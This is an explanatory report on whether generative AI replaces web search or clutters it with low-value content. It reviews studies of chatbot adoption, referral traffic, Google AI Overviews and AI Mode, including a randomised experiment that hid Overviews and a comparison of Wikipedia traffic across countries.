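# Generative AI and web search: does it replace search, or degrade it with low-value content?

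## How search sends readers to websites, and the two predictions about AI

A web search engine takes a query and returns a list of web pages likely to answer it. Google runs by far the largest. For most of the web's history, people used a search engine to find a page, then read the answer on that website. Generative AI, which is software that writes text or makes images on request, affects both steps. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, can answer a question without sending anyone to a website. Generative AI can also fill a website with articles at almost no cost.

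One prediction is that AI answers will replace searching and the website visits that follow from it. The other is that cheap AI-written pages will crowd the results and make good pages harder to find. Google disputes the first and says that AI makes people search more while still sending them to websites. Testing these claims requires tracing several steps. A person enters a query and clicks on a result, the visit earns the website some income, and that income pays for new pages.

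### From web page to results page

When someone types a query, a search engine looks through an index it built beforehand, not the live web. Google's guide to how Search works divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving results.

There is no central register of web pages, so Google finds new ones with programs called crawlers, which follow links from pages already on its list. Website owners can also submit a list of their pages, called a sitemap. Google's crawler, Googlebot, downloads the text, images and video on a page. An algorithm determines which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it downloads from each. Owners can shut a crawler out with robots.txt, a small file that lists what crawlers may fetch.

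Software then analyses each page and stores the results in the index, a very large database. It groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show. Many pages are never indexed. Google does not guarantee any page a place in the index, and it lists low quality among the common reasons for leaving a page out.

When a query arrives, the engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by estimated relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors. The searcher's location is one of them, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different pages in Paris and Hong Kong. Google says it doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. Selecting pages for a query is generally called retrieval.

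The second prediction, that generative AI will degrade search with low-value content, can come true only if Google indexes that content and ranks it where searchers will see it.

A search results page combines adverts with unpaid links to outside websites. The unpaid links are called organic results, and a click on one is an organic click. American search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, nearly 40% of the country's internet advertising revenue, according to figures cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Google was also answering some searches on the results page well before it showed text written by a language model. It displayed sports scores and "featured snippets", which are passages copied from a single website. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that these older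 boxes act much as AI summaries do, since they offer an answer at once and push the organic links down the page. Industry counts of how often featured snippets appear range from 11% to 80%, so even the situation before AI is uncertain.

A referral is a visit that reaches a website through a link on another service, such as a search engine or chatbot. The click-through rate of a link is the number of clicks on it divided by the number of times it appears. A zero-click search is one after which the user clicks on no link. A search counts as zero-click whether the user found what they wanted on the results page, such as the date of the next full moon, or gave up after scrolling through bad results.

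### Crawling in exchange for visits

A crawler copies a publisher's work without paying for it. Publishers put up with this because it brought them readers, and Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that many even encouraged it. Liz Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, speaks of a "value exchange with the web" in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*.

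The value of a visit depends on the site. A newspaper can show the reader adverts or sell a subscription, while the organisation behind Wikipedia asks for donations, and the owner of a hobby site may only want to know that somebody read it. Visits bring in enough money that James Vincent of The Verge, quoted in The Week, wrote that Google's search engine "underwrites the economy of the modern web".

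AI answers strain the exchange of content for visits because crawlers still collect websites' pages, but readers may not visit them. Sadeddine and colleagues see no equivalent bargain between publishers and the companies that offer language models, apart from licensing deals with some large publishers. Google's case is unusual because its links and AI answers draw on the same index. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an AI answer in Search can link to a page only if the page is in the ordinary search index and eligible to appear in Search with a text snippet.

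### How an AI answer comes about

An AI answer is any generated reply to an information query, whichever product gives it. These products usually use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first turns the question into one or more searches. Google's guide to generative AI features gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may search separately for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google calls this technique query fan-out. The system then retrieves matching pages and passes their text, along with the original question, to a language model, which writes a reply from that material, normally with links to some of the pages.

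Generative AI products differ in where the answer appears and whether the user asked for an AI answer. People choose to use a chatbot, which may search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. In the second case, there may be no page to link to.

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places on its ordinary results page, usually above the links, without the user choosing it. Google made it part of default search in the United States in May 2024. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a location in Virginia over 40 days in March and April 2026, and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending queries are not a sample of all searches, so the overall rate for Google may differ from 13.7%. The gap between questions and other queries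 is more informative, because a short answer is most likely to be enough when the query is a question.

AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface, which replaces the list of links with a generated answer. Google recommends it for comparisons and for questions that might once have taken several searches. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it made up 6.8% of searches in October in data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. The boundary between AI Mode and AI Overviews is fading. Pichai describes them as one search experience, and Goodwin credits AI Overviews with driving AI Mode's growth. People who count searches now have to decide whether to include follow-up questions in AI Mode.

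### Substitution, complementarity, degradation

Substitution is the claim that people use AI answers in place of searches or website visits they would otherwise have made. They may ask a chatbot instead of searching, or they may still search but read the generated answer on the results page and not click on a result. These two versions of the claim need different evidence.

Alan Antin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicted on 19 February 2024 that traditional search volume would drop 25% by 2026 because chatbots and similar tools were becoming "substitute answer engines" (Gartner, 2024). In October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The two claims are not directly comparable, because Antin's forecast covered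 traditional search and Google's total appears to include AI Mode.

Publishers mostly warn about losing visits. Vincent raised this concern while Google was still experimenting with AI summaries, and said that replacing links with them would bring "seismic" changes.

Google claims complementarity, meaning that AI answers increase useful searches and visits to websites. Google (2025) told website owners in May 2025 that people were using Search more often and were more satisfied with the results. In a fuller post for Google on 6 August 2025, Reid wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" over the year and that "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly go back to the results, had risen slightly. Reid conceded that people with a quick question may not click at all, and that traffic was moving from some sites to others, such as forums and podcasts. The post gives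 no figures that an outsider could check.

Earlier research on news aggregators such as Google News mostly supported this kind of view. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's review of that research notes that publishers in Spain lost traffic when Google News was unavailable there. But the precedent only partly applies to AI Overviews, because aggregators mainly sent readers on to the linked articles, while an AI Overview can give readers what they need on the search page.

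Google has also narrowed its case a little. In a later podcast interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves. Even if such a click is worth little to the searcher, the publisher can still benefit because the page's adverts load.

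Degradation, the claim that AI filler makes good pages harder to find, is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Kristin Tynski of the marketing agency Fractl used public AI tools to build a website in about an hour, VentureBeat reported, with 30 polished blog posts and a portrait of an author who did not exist. Tynski told The Verge that such systems allowed "content creation at essentially unlimited scale", and that both search engines and people would have difficulty recognising AI-written text. MarketMuse, which sells content software, dismissed the concern a year later in *Why AI Generated Content Won’t Break The Web*, though it was judging the language models of the time.

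The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a different argument for the claim in an essay for The New Yorker on 9 February 2023. The web developer Aaron Gustafson picked out the key passage in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a blog post named after the essay. Chiang wrote that using language models to write web pages makes sense only for repackaging what the web already contains, which companies known as content mills were already doing. Each repackaged page is one more that searchers may have to get past to reach the original. A good enough filter would answer Tynski's worry about recognition, but Chiang's argument holds even if language models never make anything up.

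### AI-written is not the same as low-value

An AI-written page is one whose text a language model generated or substantially edited, whatever its quality. AI filler is the subset of AI-written pages that exist to attract visits and add little to what is already available. If a doctor drafts advice in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English, the result is an AI-written page, but it may be very useful.

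Search results can also be bad without AI. In January 2024, the search consultant Lily Ray said Google's results were the worst of her 14-year career (Fortune, 2024). She blamed scammers and a ranking update that had moved user-generated content higher in the results.

Google judges content more by its value and purpose than by who or what wrote it. Website owners may use generative AI if the result meets the ordinary standards, but they may not create separate pages for every variation of a query mainly to manipulate rankings. The same guide distinguishes "commodity content" from original work. A list called "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers" is commodity content because anyone could have written it, while one buyer's account of waiving the inspection, including a look inside the sewer line, is original. People wrote plenty of commodity content before language models existed. The popular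 word "slop" also separates unwanted AI-generated content from the rest, as in the title of the programmer Simon Willison's post of 8 May 2024, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*.

Researchers mostly measure authorship because software can do it for huge numbers of pages. These programs, called detectors, estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Judging whether a page added anything takes a reader who knows what else was available. Even if a study's detector is accurate, the share of pages it identifies as AI-written is only an upper limit on the share that is AI filler, which may be far lower.

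### What each claim predicts

| Measure | Substitution | Complementarity | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of searches | Falls if chatbots take over queries; can hold steady if only visits disappear | Rises | Unclear: people may retry failed searches or give up |
| Clicks per search | Falls where answers appear on the results page | May fall for quick facts, but total useful clicks hold or rise | Unclear: more clicks that end in a quick return, or fewer clicks |
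| AI-written share of results | No prediction | No prediction | Rises, with filler displacing better pages |
| Searchers' success | Holds or rises if the answers are good | Rises | Falls |
| Supply of new original pages | Falls if lost visits cut income | Holds or rises | Falls if filler takes readers from good pages |

Substitution and degradation mostly concern different rows of the table, so both can be true. In the press release with Antin's forecast, Gartner also expected a "sheer amount of AI-generated content" and thought search engines would weigh quality more heavily to offset it. If ranking systems do offset it, and people keep searching and clicking, both predictions will be wrong.

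The two effects could also reinforce each other. Worse search results give people a reason to try a chatbot. In the other direction, fewer visits reduce publishers' income and their incentive to write, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe as a possible "negative feedback loop in content supply". With fewer original pages, filler would make up a larger share of the pages available to search engines and to AI systems that rely on retrieval. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which publishers stop producing and language models also run short of material.

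Substitution and complementarity conflict less often than the argument between Google and publishers suggests. Total clicks are the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search. If 100 searches used to bring 60 clicks and now bring 48, a fall of a fifth, websites as a group still get as many visits as before if the number of searches grows by a quarter. A study of behaviour on individual results pages measures only the clicks per search, so it cannot refute Reid's statement about totals, nor can a rise in searches refute the publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated a loss of about 5% for English Wikipedia by counting monthly visits from search engines, which reflect both the number of searches and the clicks per search. Their result is for one website, though, and total clicks can stay stable while some sites lose many visits and others gain them.

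Some observations fit more than one claim. Antin expected chatbots to reduce the number of searches, but searches would also fall if people gave up on bad results. More AI-written pages near the top of the results could mean that filler is outranking better pages, or that competent writers now use AI. Knowing whether searchers found what they needed helps to tell these cases apart, but this is the hardest of the five to observe because search logs seldom record it. They mostly show what people clicked.

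## Whether chatbot users search less

Someone who wants to know whether tomato plants survive a light frost can ask ChatGPT without opening a search engine. The question replaces a Google search if they would otherwise have made one, but it is an additional query if they would not have bothered to look it up. A chatbot's answer can also lead to a search, perhaps to check the advice or to buy the frost cover it recommended.

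Total search volume can't show whether chatbot users search less, because many other things also change how much people search. Google's total can grow while millions of queries move to chatbots, as long as new users and new kinds of search add more queries than Google loses. Counting the questions people ask ChatGPT doesn't show it either, because some of those questions would never have gone to Google. Researchers therefore follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, and try to estimate how much they would have searched without it.

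### Searches before and after people adopt a chatbot

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used records from Comscore, which logs web browsing on the home computers of people who agree to take part. Among about 1.18 million American users in 2022 and 2023, they found 2,041 who adopted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks in which a person used a chatbot at least once.

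The researchers compared each group of adopters with people who adopted later. They calculated the change in the adopters' weekly searches since the week before adoption, then subtracted the change over the same weeks among people who had not adopted yet. If adopters went from 35 searches to 30 while the others went from 33 to 35, the estimated effect would be 7 fewer searches a week. The researchers left out people who never adopted, since they may differ from adopters in ways that affect how much they search.

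Adopters first made about 18 more searches a week, then returned to roughly their old level, and searched less only after about five months. From week 20 onwards, they made 7.1 fewer searches a week than predicted from the comparison, or 21.7% of their earlier average of 32.7. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no change to 14 fewer searches a week.

The types of search that fell were those a chatbot could plausibly replace. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" dropped by about a third. Searches for only a website's name, such as "reddit", showed no clear fall, and most chatbots at the time gave no links that could have replaced them.

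Padilla and colleagues detected no change in total web browsing. Browsing on sites outside the 500 most popular fell by 26%, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in searches. They also found no overall fall in visits from search engines, perhaps because the searches that disappeared had seldom led to a click. But the margin of error for these visits is about half their total, so they could have fallen substantially.

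The main weakness is that people choose when to start using a chatbot. A student might try ChatGPT in the same month as starting a dissertation, search heavily while working on it, and search less after handing it in, even if ChatGPT had no effect on their searches. Padilla and colleagues consider a hidden cause unlikely because it would have to leave searches unchanged for months and then cut them sharply.

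They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which they expected chatbots not to affect, and found no significant change in these visits after adoption. But this check is too noisy to establish that adopters were as active online as before. The estimate for the later weeks was a fall of 778 page requests from an average of 649, give or take about 1,600.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found a less clear result for 4,394 Comscore users who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. According to Search Engine Journal, they visited more different websites each week after adopting. They also searched more at first and less later, but the researchers call the search estimates noisy and don't claim a lasting reduction. The rise in different websites doesn't necessarily contradict the 26% fall in page requests that Padilla and colleagues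 found on smaller sites, because a person can visit more sites while loading fewer pages on each.

By late 2024 ChatGPT could search the web, which made it a closer rival to Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, repeated the comparison on Comscore records from October 2024 to July 2025. Among 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT, weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by 8.8 in the first four weeks. By weeks 20 to 30 they were 13.8 below the predicted level, a drop of about 39% from the average before adoption.

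The same rise and fall appeared in new data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The selection problem remains, because people may have adopted ChatGPT at busy times in both periods. Shi and colleagues mention job searches and new projects, and decline to call the fall an effect of ChatGPT.

### When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to everyone

OpenAI made web search in ChatGPT available to subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with an account on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025. The last date is useful for comparing households because OpenAI, not the users, chose it. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not ChatGPT.

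ChatGPT use rose after the change, but the average effect on conventional searches was zero, give or take about 3.7 a week. In July 2026 the same researchers had reported a 9.4% fall, according to PPC Land. Both versions used Comscore records from October 2024 to July 2025, so the result evidently depends a good deal on how they analyse the data. The comparison group matters too, because comparing ChatGPT users with Gemini users would hide part of any fall if Gemini users were also replacing searches.

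The average may also combine households that responded differently. The typical ChatGPT household in the study made 18.5 searches a week. Households that had searched less than that cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or about 36%, while heavier searchers showed no clear change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. Before February, lighter searchers more often went from a search engine to online tools, such as a maths solver, while heavier searchers more often went to social media. ChatGPT can solve maths problems, but it can't replace YouTube for someone who wants to watch a video there.

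The recorded growth in ChatGPT use seems too small to explain the 36% fall in searches. In the lighter group, sessions rose by only 0.11 a week, or about one extra session every nine weeks, so searches fell by roughly 34 for each extra session. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Comscore's records capture very few conversations by people without an account, the group in this comparison. Some of the lost searches may also have moved to ChatGPT on a phone, which these desktop records miss. Alternatively, something other than ChatGPT may have reduced the searches.

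An experiment that gave chatbots to a random group of people would avoid much of this uncertainty. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment on AI Overviews, but they describe the research comparing chatbots with search engines as mainly observational. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries, but they recorded what search services displayed, so their results can't show whether people search less.

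The adoption studies make it likely that some people replace some searches with chatbot use, especially for questions that a short answer can settle. They don't establish how large the effect is, and the best-timed comparison found no average fall in searches.

### Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall

Chatbots had far too few users in their first years to shrink traditional search by a quarter, the drop Gartner forecast by 2026. In Shi and colleagues' data, at most about 7.9% of households visited ChatGPT in any month. If those households had searched as much as everyone else and then all cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%.

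Search Engine Roundtable's *Traditional Search Is Not Declining, Says Sparktoro* covers a separate set of records from millions of American devices. SparkToro, an audience research company, found that use of traditional search engines fell by less than 1% over two and a half years, while the share of people using AI tools rose from 8% to 38%. More than 95% of Americans still used a search engine every month.

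In Shi and colleagues' panel, the share of households using Google on a computer stayed near 49% each month, but searches per household declined from March to July 2025. Part of the decline could be seasonal, since people may use their computers less in summer.

Alphabet counted queries, not people, when it reported faster growth in October 2026. The forecast that traditional searches would fall by a quarter was almost certainly wrong, even with AI Mode excluded from Google's total. Similarweb put AI Mode at 6.8% of searches, so traditional searches on Google could have fallen that much only if Google's total had shrunk by about a fifth, but the total grew.

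Google says AI makes people search more, but this is also hard to confirm. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, participants made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and those who had AI Overviews hidden made about as many as those who saw them. The experiment was too small to rule out a 10% difference in either direction.

Growth at Google also does not mean that few queries moved to chatbots. *AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* (2026), a brief summary of market research, puts Google's share of search at 89% in 2023 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the whole market, including chatbots, grew by 26%. These figures are weak, but they illustrate how Google could lose share without losing volume. If the market grew from 100 to 126, Google's volume would have stayed at about 89 while its share fell by 18 points. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the chatbots'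 new volume would have gone to Google if chatbots did not exist.

### How much ChatGPT use is searching

ChatGPT now has enough users that any drop in their web searching would matter. It had 700 million weekly users by summer 2025, according to Tech Digest. In November 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI said it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. He also said its "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*).

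People also use ChatGPT to write emails, fix code and get practical advice, so any comparison with Google depends on which requests count as searches. Tech Digest reported that economists from OpenAI and Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations and classed 24% of them as information seeking in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, written for Ahrefs, which sells tools to website owners, Stox used a much broader definition and counted 65% of ChatGPT use as search.

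The result depends heavily on the definition used. Google announced in January 2025 that it handles 5 trillion searches a year, which Stox converts to 13.7 billion a day. The first three rows below compare ChatGPT with that daily figure.

| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Date | Share of Google's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, 2.5 billion a day (Stox) | July 2025 | 18% |
| The 65% of use that Ahrefs treats as search (Stox) | July 2025 | 12% |
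| Information seeking only, if 24% of prompts qualify | July 2025 | About 4% |
| Questions that make ChatGPT search the web (OpenAI) | November 2026 | About 20% |

OpenAI's definition in the last row is reported in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026), which adds that traffic data show a different result. The definition leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from its training, such as the meaning of a word, even though many people would have typed those into Google. OpenAI could also raise the count by making ChatGPT search the web more often.

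The Google search volume behind OpenAI's comparison is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues note that The Verge's report of the claim gives no source for it, and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, also objects to the missing baseline. If Google still handled 13.7 billion searches a day, a fifth would be about 2.7 billion, which is more than all the prompts ChatGPT received a day in July 2025, including requests to write or code. Growth in users could explain part of the difference, but the 12% and one-fifth figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

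These percentages don't measure Google's losses, because they include questions people would never have searched for. A conversation may also contain several follow-up questions where a Google user would have made one search and read a page.

### How many visits ChatGPT sends to websites

When a query does move to ChatGPT, websites lose most of the visits it might have brought. Stox found that Google sent websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT did. According to PPC Land, the comparison covered 76,000 websites that use Ahrefs to measure their visitors.

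The ratio is nearly the same in Shi and colleagues' records, which come from American households' computers instead of from websites. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Google sent these households to outside sites 31.5 million times and ChatGPT did so 168,111 times, a ratio of 187 to 1.

Much of the gap in visits exists because people used Google more. But if ChatGPT had 12% of Google's search volume, as Stox estimated, a Google search still led to about 23 times as many visits as a ChatGPT search.

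Shi and colleagues also found that 31.1% of Google queries led to at least one visit, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, even though a session can contain several questions. The gap was almost as wide within the same household, so it is not just that ChatGPT attracts people who click less. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it in ten months, against about a tenth of those that used Google.

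The 5.4% figure is less certain than the totals. It amounts to about 22,000 sessions, but 168,111 visits came from ChatGPT, so either these sessions averaged seven or eight visits each or many visits came from conversations missing from the records. However, a separate check of individual messages in July 2025 also found a low rate, with a visit after only 1.3% of them.

Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email would not have visited a website anyway, so a low rate does not by itself mean that websites lose visits. The rate also rose from about 2.6% of sessions in the first month to a peak of 6.7%. These figures are more than a year old, and ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since then.

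ChatGPT sends visitors to a different mix of sites than Google does. Reference sites' share of referrals was 13 percentage points larger from ChatGPT than from Google, and online tools, academic sites and sites for programmers also did relatively well. Social media's share was almost 16 points smaller. The share going to sites funded by advertising was 27.5 points smaller, so the publishers that most need a large number of readers benefit least.

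ChatGPT's referrals were also spread more evenly across websites than Google's, which could in principle help the small sites that lost traffic in Padilla and colleagues' study. But Google sent 187 times as many visits, so even a site whose share of ChatGPT's referrals was ten times its share of Google's would get almost 19 visits from Google for each one from ChatGPT.

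## How AI answers on Google's results page change clicking

Most chatbot users still search on Google, where they now see AI answers they did not ask for. An AI Overview can make visiting a website unnecessary, but its links might also lead people to pages they would otherwise have missed.

Comparing results pages that have an AI Overview with pages that don't is not enough to measure how Overviews affect clicking. Google is most likely to show an Overview for a question, and many questions have short answers. Someone who asks when the clocks go back is unlikely to visit a website, with or without an Overview. A fair test needs the same kinds of search in both groups of pages. Google must have run such tests internally, Saharsh Agarwal said in an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Agarwal and Ananya Sen had no access to Google's systems, so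 they changed the results page inside people's browsers.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited American desktop users through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that checked their recent browsing history and screened out people who seemed to use the computer mainly for paid surveys. Of the 1,065 people who qualified, the extension randomly gave 396 the ordinary Google results page, 374 the same page without AI Overviews, and 295 AI Mode for every search.

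For the group without Overviews, the extension deleted any Overview Google produced, moved the other results up, and recorded that an Overview would have appeared. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the two groups on searches for which Google had produced an Overview. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so few can have clicked differently because they guessed the study's purpose.

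Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.61 organic clicks per search when the Overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. The count includes clicks on links inside the Overview, so this is a net loss. The share of zero-click searches, which send nobody to a website, was 54% with the Overview hidden and 72% with it visible.

On the remaining searches, where Google had produced no Overview, both groups saw an ordinary page and clicked about equally often, 0.63 times per search in one group and 0.66 in the other. If one group had happened to be more inclined to click in general, a larger gap should have appeared on these searches too.

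These figures come from the April 2026 draft. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and the results changed only slightly. Their August summary uses the revised results, which PPC Land reported in more detail.

| Searches with an Overview | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all searches | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Clicks per search, Overview visible | 0.38 | 0.37 |
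| Fall in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview visible | 72% | 73% |

Agarwal and Sen publicly registered the plan for their study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before recruitment began. They listed clicks among the main outcomes, so they did not pick that measure after seeing the data. They ended up with fewer participants than the planned total of about 1,500, but their calculations suggested that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

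Two weeks is a short time, and people might later get used to Overviews and scroll past them. About 60% of participants kept the extension after the main experiment. Agarwal and Sen then swapped the two groups, so people who had seen Overviews lost them and the others got them back. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent in both periods. A lasting difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the swap doesn't show how people will behave after several more years of Overviews.

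The experiment also left out phones. An Overview can fill the whole height of a phone screen, as Pixel Envy points out, so the loss could be larger there.

### Which clicks disappear

Nearly all of the loss came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. On those searches, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32. When the Overview appeared further down, people clicked as often as when it was hidden. Moving every Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people want a website anyway.

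The highest-ranked websites lost the most clicks. The first organic result got 0.12 clicks per search when an AI Overview appeared above it, compared with 0.23 without one, a drop of almost half. Results further down lost fewer clicks because they received fewer to begin with.

According to PPC Land, the revised paper classes 71% of searches as informational, meaning that the person wanted to learn something. Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 0.26 per informational search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches, so they could have missed a moderate drop.

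AI Overviews reduced clicking more among people over 37 and among people who said they were comfortable using AI tools. The effect was about the same for men and women.

Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on adverts. People clicked on an advert in about 2 of every 100 searches that produced an Overview, whether or not they saw the Overview. Google earns money from those clicks, so there is no sign in the experiment that Overviews reduced its advertising income as they reduced visits to websites. But with so few advert clicks, the experiment could not have detected a small change.

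The links inside Overviews made up for little of the loss. In their August summary, Agarwal and Sen put them at about 8% of all clicks. Some websites may do much better. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports that one site opted out of Google's AI features as a test and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. That estimate covers AI Mode as well as Overviews. The site's ordinary listings may also have gained clicks after the opt-out, in which case it lost less than 21% overall.

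### Whether the lost visits were worth having

Google's main defence is Reid's argument that Overviews mostly remove brief visits of little value. If that were true, hiding Overviews would bring those visits back and lower the average quality of visits. The drop should be easy to see, because the restored clicks made up about 40% of all clicks on the affected searches.

Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, or how long they stayed. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes this as no measurable difference, which is safer than saying the visits were equally good. The extension could not record whether visitors subscribed or bought anything, which a publisher would also want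 to know.

Sen suggested to Seufert some ways Google might also be right. Google may count purchases, or look at particular kinds of search that the experiment was too small to examine. It may also be talking about people who click on links inside Overviews. PPC Land reported that Reid had described those clicks as showing more intent to buy and leading to longer visits. That could be true even if Overviews lead many ordinary visitors to stop clicking, because the few people who still click may be especially interested.

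If Overviews save people effort, losing them should make searching less pleasant. At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The groups with and without Overviews both gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 on each question. Agarwal cautions that people may not remember a small convenience two weeks later. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers were correct. Still, the survey could detect a large difference, since people sent to AI Mode were much less satisfied.

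### What happened in AI Mode

AI Mode reduced clicks more than Overviews did. In the April draft, people made 0.36 organic clicks per search in AI Mode, compared with 0.52 on the ordinary results page and 0.64 on the page without Overviews. These averages cover all searches, including those for which Google would not have shown an Overview. About 70% of AI Mode searches ended without a click, compared with 60% on the ordinary page.

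Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained. Asking about a holiday destination, then hotels, then the weather would count as three searches on the ordinary page but one in AI Mode. AI Mode's clicks per question were therefore probably even lower than its clicks per search.

The evidence from the AI Mode part of the experiment is much weaker, because many people avoided AI Mode by uninstalling the extension or adding a second one to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed presumably minded AI Mode least, and they may also differ from the others in how often they click.

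Even among those who stayed, satisfaction ratings averaged 1.14 points lower than in the group with the ordinary page, according to PPC Land. But the extension sent them to AI Mode for every search, including searches for a website they already knew. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may like it better, and they may have been less likely to click anyway.

### From one search to total clicks

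The 38% fall in clicks applies only to searches with an Overview, so websites' total visits from Google fall by less. Suppose people make 100 searches and, without Overviews, would click an average of 0.61 times per search, for a total of 61 clicks. If Google shows an Overview on 42 of those searches, and each loses an average of 0.23 clicks, the total drops by about 10 clicks to 51, or about 16%.

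The assumption that all searches would draw 0.61 clicks on average is nearly right, since searches without an Overview drew 0.63 to 0.66. Agarwal and Sen's totals per person give a similar result. Among participants who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw Overviews made about 51 organic clicks each, roughly 15% fewer than the approximately 60 made by those who didn't.

The overall loss of clicks depends on how often Google shows Overviews. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found them on 18% of searches in March 2025. If each one had the same effect as in the experiment, total clicks would have fallen by only about 7%. Google can therefore reduce traffic to websites by showing Overviews on more searches.

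People might also search more because they like Overviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that Overviews were increasing the types of queries that show them by over 10%, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Agarwal and Sen's experiment was too small to confirm or rule out an increase of that size.

Pichai's figure would be too small to make up for the lost clicks in any case. When each search brings 38% fewer clicks, people have to make about 60% more searches of that type for websites to get as many visits as before.

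### What happened to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. These counts cover far more people than the experiment, but those people were not randomly assigned to see Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan instead used the difference in release dates between countries. Google made Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025.

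About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. Visits to the German article on volcanoes can therefore give an idea of how visits to the English one would have changed without Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan made this comparison for 499,927 articles that exist in both languages, using data from December 2023 to December 2024.

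The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Overviews can't explain all of that, because visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557 (10.8%). If visits to the English articles had fallen at the same rate, they would have dropped to about 3,764. The actual number was 5.45% lower than that, which is the estimated effect of Overviews. The same calculation with 530,873 French articles gives 4.82%.

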